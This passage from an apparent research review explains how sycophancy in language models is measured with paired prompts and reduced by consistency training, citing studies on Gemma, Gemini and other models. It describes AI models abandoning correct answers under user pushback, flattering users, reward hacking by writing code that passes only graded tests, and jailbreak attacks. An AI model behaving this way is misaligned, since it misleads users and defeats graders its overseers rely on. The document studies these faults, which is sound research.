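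This test needs two conversations, even though one contains both the old answer and the new one, because the model might also have changed its answer if the user had simply asked again. In a proper prompt pair, the two conversations are identical up to the first answer. The user then objects in one and sends a neutral message in the other. Yao and colleagues used "Please give your final answer" as the neutral message.

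When the user simply objected, the released assistants in the study changed more than half of their least firm correct answers, and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of them. On the 20% of questions where their answers were firmest, the assistants still changed 6% to 52% of their correct answers. Naming another option had a larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question switched only 12% to 52% of those answers.

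In several models, once the user had named an option, how firmly the model held its answer made almost no difference to whether it switched. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers. If the user's disagreement acted as evidence of a fixed strength, it would overturn firm answers less often than loose ones, so Yao and colleagues call this pattern compliance with the disagreement. Qwen2.5 was an exception, changing nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

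A model shouldn't be required to keep its first answer when that answer was wrong, because "Are you sure?" is also a reasonable request to check. A model that never changes its answer would pass a test that measures only invariance. Testers therefore usually count only the cases where the first answer was right, so they still need an answer key. Responses are harder to judge when the objection includes a reason, since the model should sometimes accept that reason.

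### Where the two kinds of agreement come from

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points.

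Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and add preference training near the end. Yao and colleagues tested models at each of these stages and found that the two behaviours first appear at different stages. Base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, but they mostly keep their answers under a bare objection. Models start giving way to bare objections when they are fine-tuned on example conversations, before any preference training.

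Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about timing. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

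One of their numbers seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the two tests used different user messages. The base version of Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers 59% of the time on a benchmark in which the user disputes the model's answer, proposes another, and then offers justifications and citations. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, the same base model switched on about half of the questions. It kept most of its answers only when the objection had no content. Two tests of "pushback" can therefore rank the same models differently, depending on what the user's message contains.

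Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, ran clean and wrapped prompts through three small open models, then copied internal signals from the clean run into the wrapped one to see which signals restored the correct answer. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried the user's opinion. Largely the same heads carried it when the user described an answer without naming it, and when the user proposed an answer after the model had answered. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

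Their control condition tests for equivariance. With no opinion in the prompt, they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so a model that tracks the content has to answer with a different letter. This let them distinguish the heads that carry the opinion from those that retrieve whatever answer the model gives. Switching off a few opinion heads in Llama 3.1 removed most of the agreement with the stated opinion and left accuracy on clean prompts almost unchanged, but the signal was more spread out in the other two models. Training on prompt pairs is the more common remedy, and it doesn't require knowing which heads carry the opinion.

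### False premises

Sharma and colleagues also asked the assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" presented as a work by Sylvia Plath. The researchers had first checked that each assistant could name the true author when asked, but the assistants still frequently went along with the mistake.

One prompt in this test asks who wrote the poem, and the other asks for an analysis of "this poem by Sylvia Plath". The output relation is that the second answer must not accept something that contradicts the first. Sharma and colleagues checked this by searching each analysis for the poets' names, and counted it as a failure if it contained the wrong name but not the right one. An assistant that wrote "I don't think this is by Plath" without mentioning Donne would therefore also have failed.

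The test can only find premises that the model rejects when asked about them directly. If the model wrongly credits Plath in both runs, its answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Premises about the user's own life are even harder to test, because there is often no separate question to ask. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for "social sycophancy", includes 3,777 statements with unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me." Eleven models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did worst, at about 95%.

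A tester could swap in the opposite premise, "I think my partner cares about me," and see whether the model accepts that too. Accepting both would prove very little, since the two users have different partners and both may be right. In the MSG example from Pres and colleagues, the opposite premises concern the same substance, so agreeing with both is a contradiction. The swap therefore works for claims about shared facts but not for claims about a user's life, which the model knows about only from what the user says.

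### Both sides of a moral conflict

Two prompts can again share the same facts if each tells one person's side of the same quarrel. Cheng and colleagues started from posts on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Each model then judged both versions and had to answer either that the narrator was at fault or that the narrator was not.

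This is an equivariance. When the narrator changes, the word "you" refers to a different person, so the verdict on "you" should change while the verdict on each person stays the same. There are four possible results for each pair:

| Original, told by the person readers cleared | Retold by the other person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | At fault | Consistent, and agrees with the readers |
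| At fault | Not at fault | Consistent, but disagrees with the readers |
| Not at fault | Not at fault | Counts as moral sycophancy |
| At fault | At fault | Violates the equivariance, but doesn't count |

The models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and September 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

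A single verdict can't show whether a model that sides with a user whom Reddit condemned is flattering the user or has different moral standards from Reddit's readers. The swap can distinguish the two, because a model with unusual but stable standards would land in the second row of the table and would not count as sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, a 2026 comparison of chat interfaces with developer access, likewise treats favouring both opposing users as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements.

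However, the published score does not fully measure equivariance. A model that condemned every narrator would score a perfect 0% and still break the rule on every pair. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The score also assumes that exactly one person is at fault. A model that thinks neither person did anything wrong would clear both narrators without contradicting itself. Asking for a verdict on both people in each version would remove this ambiguity, because the tester could then compare the model's verdicts on the same person across the two versions.

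An even bigger difficulty is that the two versions may not describe the same conflict. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If the retelling omits the lie or insult that put someone in the wrong, clearing both narrators may be the model's right response to the text it was given. Restricting the test to faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The measured rate was 49% for DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, and 66% for DeepSeek V3.

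One-word verdicts also leave out much of what a user would read. When the models in the ELEPHANT study could write freely, they emotionally validated both narrators in 60% of pairs and accepted both narrators' framing in 76%. GPT-5, which scored a fairly low 22% on verdicts, accepted both framings in 81% of pairs. Both narrators may have good reason to be upset, so validating both isn't a contradiction in the way that clearing both is, and a stricter output relation covers less of this behaviour.

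### Flattery given to everyone

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something had gone wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

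According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

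Prompt pairs might have caught some of this behaviour. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A tester could have described the same dispute in an angry tone and a calm one to see whether the advice changed. But comparing answers would miss a model that calls every idea brilliant, because the model gives the same answer to both prompts. Chen and colleagues treat such unwarranted praise as separate from sycophantic agreement, where the model changes a correct answer to match the user's.

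Changing the work instead of the user doesn't help much either. Suppose an honest marker gives two essays a 5 and a 7, and a flattering marker adds two points to every mark whatever the user's opinion, giving a 7 and a 9. Adding the same amount to every mark doesn't change whether two marks are equal, which is higher or how far apart they are, so a relation that uses only these comparisons can't detect the inflation. It would show only near the top of the scale, where the marker can't add the full two points.

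To detect it, testers need a standard from outside the model. OpenAI's trial compared the new model with something else, but it measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. Testers can also compare the model with people. Cheng and colleagues found that, on general requests for advice, the models emotionally validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for human responders, and avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people. A model can do both regardless of what the user thinks, so changing the user's opinion in the prompt would not reveal either behavior.

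Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. People aren't a perfect standard, since commenters on Reddit can be needlessly harsh. ELEPHANT describes its human baseline as pragmatic and leaves open how a model should ideally behave. Someone still has to decide how much praise or comfort a person should get, because a requirement that only compares the model's own runs doesn't specify the right amount.

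### Which forms reduce to a comparison of runs

In the table, a form of sycophancy reduces fully if a violation of the relation is itself the fault, provided that the prompts match and the tester has allowed for chance. It reduces partly if the tester also needs information that the two runs don't contain, or if the relation covers only some cases of that form.

| Form of sycophancy | What changes between the runs | What the outputs must satisfy | Does it reduce? | What the test misses |
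|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a suggested answer | The user names an option without giving a reason | Same answer | Fully | How much weight a firm model gives the opinion |
| Biased feedback | The user likes, dislikes or claims to have written the work | Same faults and same overall judgement | Fully | Praise that is too high in both runs |
| Giving way to an objection | After the first answer, the user objects or sends a neutral message | Same final answer, if the first was right | Partly | Stubbornness when the first answer was wrong |
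| Accepting a false premise | The user asks about a fact directly or takes a false version for granted | The second answer doesn't accept what the first denies | Partly | Errors the model makes in both runs, and assumptions about the user's own life |
| Taking the narrator's side | The other person in the conflict tells the story | Same verdict on each person | Fully | Validation that stops short of a verdict |
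| Praise or vagueness for everyone | Nothing that affects the behaviour | No relation between runs detects it | Not at all | The whole fault, without an outside standard |

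## Training Gemini to ignore a user's suggested answer

Developers can use clean and wrapped prompts to train a model as well as to test it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with four open Gemma models and the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's reasoning mode off. They compared two forms of consistency training, which trains a model to answer related prompts alike, usually with its own outputs as targets. One form matches the model's answers, and the other matches its internal activations.

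### Matching the answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method that matches answers and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works like this:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its answer, including any reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
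3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded answer when it gets the wrapped prompt.

If x̃ is the wrapped prompt and y₁, y₂, ... are the tokens of the recorded answer, training minimizes

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x̃, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

A token adds 0.11 to this loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the wrapped prompt, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

The template from Pres and colleagues requires the two answers to match but doesn't specify which one should change. BCT fixes the clean answer before training starts and changes only the response to the wrapped prompt, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes without any cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can make an already sycophantic model worse.

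The method needs no answer key if the cue points to a random option, as it did for Chua and colleagues. They let the user be right some of the time so that the model's reasoning would have no relation to the cue. In the training pairs of Irpan and colleagues, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so the developer has to know the right one. A model could partly learn from such data that suggested options are wrong. Irpan and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this, because its suggestions are always wrong too.

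### Matching the activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. These lists make up the residual stream. The numbers for later tokens depend on those for earlier ones, which is how a suggestion at the start of a prompt can affect the answer.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. Like Chen and colleagues, they copied signals from a clean run into a wrapped one, but they replaced the whole residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, at every layer and position. With this patching, the model avoided the user's wrong option 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching only layer 20 raised the rate to 65%.

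The 86% is about as high as one could expect. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Gemma 2 2B gets about 61% of them right without a cue. A model that accurate would pick the user's wrong option about 13% of the time even without the suggestion, so patching every layer removed almost all of the suggestion's effect.

Patching isn't practical in a real conversation because the developer has no clean version of what the user wrote. Activation consistency training, or ACT, instead changes the model's weights so that it produces similar activations by itself. Its loss is

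ℓ = averageₜ,ₗ ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped; θ) − sg(hₜ,ₗ(clean; θ₀))‖²

Here h is the residual stream at token t and layer l, θ is the weights being trained, and θ₀ is the weights before training. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the clean activations constant, so that training adjusts only the wrapped ones. If training could adjust both, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every prompt the same activations.

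The average covers only the shared suffix, the longest stretch of tokens that both prompts end with. If the user's opinion comes first, the suffix is the whole question. Irpan and colleagues restricted the average this way after training on all positions was unstable. If the opinion comes last, ACT has few tokens to train on, because the prompts may share only a marker at the end.

BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart even as its answers became more alike. Training with ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore satisfy a relation between its outputs without processing the two prompts the same way.

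### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues included two baselines. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the other was its response to the wrapped prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated for Chua and colleagues.

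The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong option. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
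| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT made every model less sycophantic, by 10 to 13 points for Gemma and 3 points for Gemini, which had less room to improve. It didn't lower accuracy on any Gemma model, but Gemini lost 1.2 points. ACT did about as well on Gemma. On Gemini, its gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well against sycophancy, but for Gemini the evidence supports only BCT. DPO had the best result on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

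These gains are larger than they look, because a model could reach 100% only by also answering every question correctly. With the same allowance for chance as before, BCT removed roughly 30% to 45% of the suggestion's effect, depending on the model. That is still much less than the 86% reduction Chua and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Irpan and colleagues also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. On one test set, BCT lowered the share of attacks that worked on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT lowered it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini answer fewer harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. On a set of these requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT, and to 95.2% after ACT.

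### Fresh answers and stale ones

Developers often fine-tune a new model on stored answers that people or older models wrote. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways in which such answers go stale:

- *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes its guidelines and the stored answers keep teaching the old ones.
- *Capability staleness* occurs when a weaker model wrote the answers, so that the new model learns to imitate worse work.

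In consistency training, the current model writes the answers it trains on, so they reflect whatever its other training has taught it. This should solve specification staleness, and Irpan and colleagues argue that it does but don't test it. They did test capability staleness, with mixed results. In the sycophancy experiment, training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, the stored answers came from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini. Gemini trained on these answered 87.5% of the harmless requests, more than after BCT, although 11.2% of attacks still worked. Its MMLU accuracy was half a point lower than with BCT.

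Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous model generation may have been too recent to cause harm. They also ask whether staleness comes from differences in ability or in style. The sycophancy experiment can't separate the two, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is both weaker than Gemini and made by a different company.

Irpan and colleagues argue more broadly that some alignment problems are better seen as consistency problems than as a search for the best response. Pres and colleagues take a similar position. The view fits suggested answers well, because the model already has an answer and only needs to keep it. It fits jailbreaks less well. For their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were disguised. They had to know that refusing was right before they could train the model to do it consistently.

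### Training on what the model writes after the cue

In BCT the model practises on answers that it wrote without seeing the cue. It gets no correction on what it would actually write after the cue, such as a line of reasoning that starts well and then drifts toward the user's option. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this part of the method. Their version goes as follows:

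1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher, and train a second copy, the student.
2. Have the student answer the wrapped prompt.
3. Give the teacher the clean prompt and compute how probable each token of the student's answer is under the teacher.
4. Make a token less likely if the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does, and more likely in the opposite case.
5. Repeat with new answers from the updated student.

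The quantity for each token is

δₜ = ln p_student(yₜ | wrapped, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁) − ln p_teacher(yₜ | clean, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the user suggests B, and the student writes "B" with probability 0.8, while the teacher would have written it with probability 0.1. Then δ is ln 8, or about 2.08, and training pushes the student away from "B". Summing δ over each answer and averaging over the student's answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. Training therefore aims to keep the probabilities the same, which is the kind of requirement a model needs when its answers are sampled.

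Han and colleagues compared their method with BCT on three models that reason before answering. The test used 6,000 prompt pairs built from 2,000 MMLU questions that weren't in the training data. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong option, and the second is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both prompts.

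| Model | Untrained | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 84.3 | 12.9 / 84.6 | 8.6 / 89.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 78.4 | 12.0 / 86.0 | 8.9 / 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 86.2 | 8.7 / 87.6 | 6.7 / 90.3 |

On average, the models chose the user's option 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The share of matching pairs, which measures the relational specification itself, improved less. BCT made Qwen3-8B less sycophantic but barely changed its share of matching pairs. Even after on-policy training, 10% to 13% of pairs got different answers. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain these differences. However, an extra sentence can alter a long chain of reasoning without pulling it toward the user's option. Because the failure rate was this high on questions much like the training data, the method is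 far from guaranteeing consistency.

Han and colleagues argue that BCT teaches a model to memorize surface features of its training answers, which damages its other abilities. After BCT against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following, compared with at most about 7 after on-policy training. BCT against jailbreaks lowered its score on the mathematics benchmark from 90.6% to 6.8%, while on-policy training lowered it to 88.4%.

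The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these figures. On-policy training against jailbreaks cut Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as much as BCT did. In the jailbreak runs, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for BCT as for on-policy training, so each step changed the weights more, which may explain some of the damage. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained Gemma and Gemini with BCT.

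Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on at least 94% of held-out requests against the untrained models and on at most 1.2% after on-policy training. The average success rate reported against BCT varies from 5% to 13% in different parts of the paper, so the size of on-policy training's advantage over BCT is unclear.

### Transfer to other cues

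Most of these sycophancy results come from tests that resemble the training data, in which a user names a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on that cue alone and then tested it on eight others. Before training, the model gave the biased answer 43 percentage points more often with a cue than without one, on average across the eight cues. Training reduced this gap to 27 points. Training on the model's own answers to prompts without cues reduced it to 38, so not all of the improvement came from consistency.

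The effect of training varied a lot by cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 50% of its correct answers before training and 17% after. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong option, the excess fell only from 67 to 59 points. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that training helped little here because a swap adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

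Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B: BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and rate matching. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. All four methods reduced the effect of the cue they trained on, but the improvement carried over less well to five other types of cue, and for BCT on Llama it didn't carry over at all.

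The training worked less well when the suggestion appeared in a new position. Gupta and colleagues put every suggestion before the question in training. When they tested with the suggestion at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow it more than before training. Chua and colleagues had varied the position in their training data. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT also worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it became half as effective against suggestions at the start.

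Gupta and colleagues also found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This meets the specification, but if users are right more often than chance, the model is discarding evidence. They tried two versions of BCT whose training targets depended on whether the suggestion was likely to be right, but both mostly just weakened the training. Their models were small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

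Training a model against one fault can reduce or worsen a quite different one, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes for Gemma 3 27B. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of suggested answers by 58%, although the training data contained no suggestions. But the success rate of jailbreaks themselves barely changed, from 49% to 51%, so it isn't clear what the model had learned. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep the model calm while a user repeatedly rejected its answers, the success rate of jailbreaks rose to 87%. They think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. None of the consistency methods they tried worked on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic.

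## Consistent answers that are wrong, evasive or deceptive

A model that answers "yes" to every question satisfies every invariance. If f(x) = c for all x, then f(g(x)) = c = f(x) for any change g, whether g rewords the question, adds the user's opinion or replaces the question with a different one. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a model meets a specification without providing any of the intended benefit. Other examples are a model that refuses every question and the ParaRel baseline that always named the most common object.

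Models that give varied answers can have a similar problem. Suppose f is invariant and h is any function that relabels its answers. Then h(f(g(x))) = h(f(x)), so the relabelled model is invariant too. If h swaps "true" and "false", it turns a model that classifies every statement correctly into one that classifies every statement wrongly, and both get the same score on any test that only checks whether two answers are equal. Running more pairs doesn't help, because the two models get the same result on every pair.

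Equivariances rule out more models. For example, a tester can require opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. A model that always outputs "yes" fails this test, but a model that is always wrong passes, since it labels a true statement false and its negation true. The tester can catch the always-wrong model with a rule about "and". If A is true and B is false, the model labels A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is a contradiction. But logical rules can't catch a model whose verdicts consistently describe a fictional world, such as one where Napoleon won at Waterloo.

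### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the negation rule to look for signs of truth inside a model without an answer key. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations. Normalize the two groups separately, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't give the groups away.
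3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations for a text into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes that. The whole loss is zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

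Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But the loss is also zero for probabilities of 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probes under both readings and kept the better result. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the "true" end without labels.

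Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that a probe can have zero loss without tracking truth, even with its labels swapped. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, and the probes often detected the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to detect her opinion. Consistency under negation therefore can't separate what is true from what somebody in the prompt believes, which is the distinction that matters for sycophancy.

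### Consistency training on models with a fault

When developers train a model for consistency, it matters which answer becomes the consistent one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability p and the right one otherwise, and training rewards agreement between two independent draws. The draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The slope of this function is 4p − 2, so agreement rises with p when p is above ½. At p = 0.6 the draws agree 52% of the time, and the easiest way to increase that rate is to give the wrong answer more often.

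Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this effect in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a paper at ICML 2026. They deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied consistency training to see whether the misbehaviour increased. Each model had one of four faults:

- *Sycophancy.* The training data were about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. In the test, the user's answer is wrong.
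- *Reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how someone grades a task. The training examples included code written to pass only the tests that the grader would run.
- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The models learned to give risky financial advice and then answered open questions on other subjects.
- *Spurious correlation.* In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance were always positive. The test used reviews that break this pattern.

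Africa and Mani started from seven open models. They trained the five smaller ones, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, five times for each fault with different random seeds, and the two with 70 billion parameters once. They then used seven methods of consistency training. Five of these have the model write answers to new prompts and fine-tune it on the results:

- one picks the most confident of three answers;
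- one ranks answers from different sampling procedures;
- one keeps answers that agree across formats;
- one has the model revise its own draft;
- one has the model score its own answer.

The other two methods are BCT and ACT, which match a model's answers or activations on clean and wrapped prompts.

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but the counts in its results add up to 682 because they include 160 runs of BCT and ACT instead of 80. The table shows how often each fault became less common across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points for BCT, ACT and a control. Negative numbers are improvements.

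| Fault | Average rate before | Runs that improved | ACT | BCT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, a share so low that it is very unlikely to be chance. ACT reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is consistent with no systematic effect, although average sycophancy rose by 10 points. The five methods that generate new answers changed sycophancy by less, between −1.7 and +7.8 points.

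The large drops in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models. According to the paper's appendix, models averaged 28% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, when guessing would give 25%. A model that can no longer do a task can't exploit its grading either, so the drops would be another case of vacuous satisfaction. Agreeing with a user takes little ability, which would explain why sycophancy didn't fall too. However, the appendix is unreliable, because one table puts each of the other five methods at about 52% on MMLU, while another gives an average of 37% for the same 482 runs.

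### Base models and the control

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the five answer-generating methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, they lowered it by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model against this effect. But the instruction-tuned model was also fine-tuned on example conversations, so the comparison can't show which stage made the difference. The difference between the versions was also specific to sycophancy, since reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

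The control in the table is greedy self-training. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely token, and then trains on these answers without any scoring, selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as many of the consistency methods did. Africa and Mani infer that much of the improvement comes from training a model on its own answers, however they are chosen.

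On average, the control had almost no effect on sycophancy, while four of the five answer-generating methods increased it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers contributes to the increase. The evidence for this is weak. Among runs that started from the same model and seed, only the method that checks agreement across formats was significantly worse than the control (p = 0.042). Most of the other methods also sampled their answers with some randomness, so selection was not their only difference from the control.

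### Why the faults moved in opposite directions

Sycophancy and reward hacking were about equally common before consistency training, at 77.6% and 76.1%. If training simply reinforced whatever a model did most of the time, both should have become worse. Africa and Mani propose that the results differed because one fault was more stable than the other. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. Some repeated the same question to raise a count, and others guessed the test cases.

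A method that rewards agreement could favour honest solutions even when a model usually cheats. Suppose a model cheats 76% of the time, divided equally among ten different tricks, and its honest solutions always look much the same. Each trick then has a probability of 7.6% and the honest solution has a probability of 24%, so the method favours the honest solution because it is the most common type of answer. If the model used the same trick every time it cheated, the method would favour cheating.

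To support the explanation, Africa and Mani measured how much the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model differed from those of a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts. The difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either one is when someone rewords a prompt. Reward-hacking tasks also allow many more kinds of answer than questions about common divisors, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

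The results for the largest models complicate the explanation further. At 70 billion parameters, the answer-generating methods made reward hacking worse in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would fit the explanation. But they offer this hypothesis after seeing the result, and they ran only one seed per condition.

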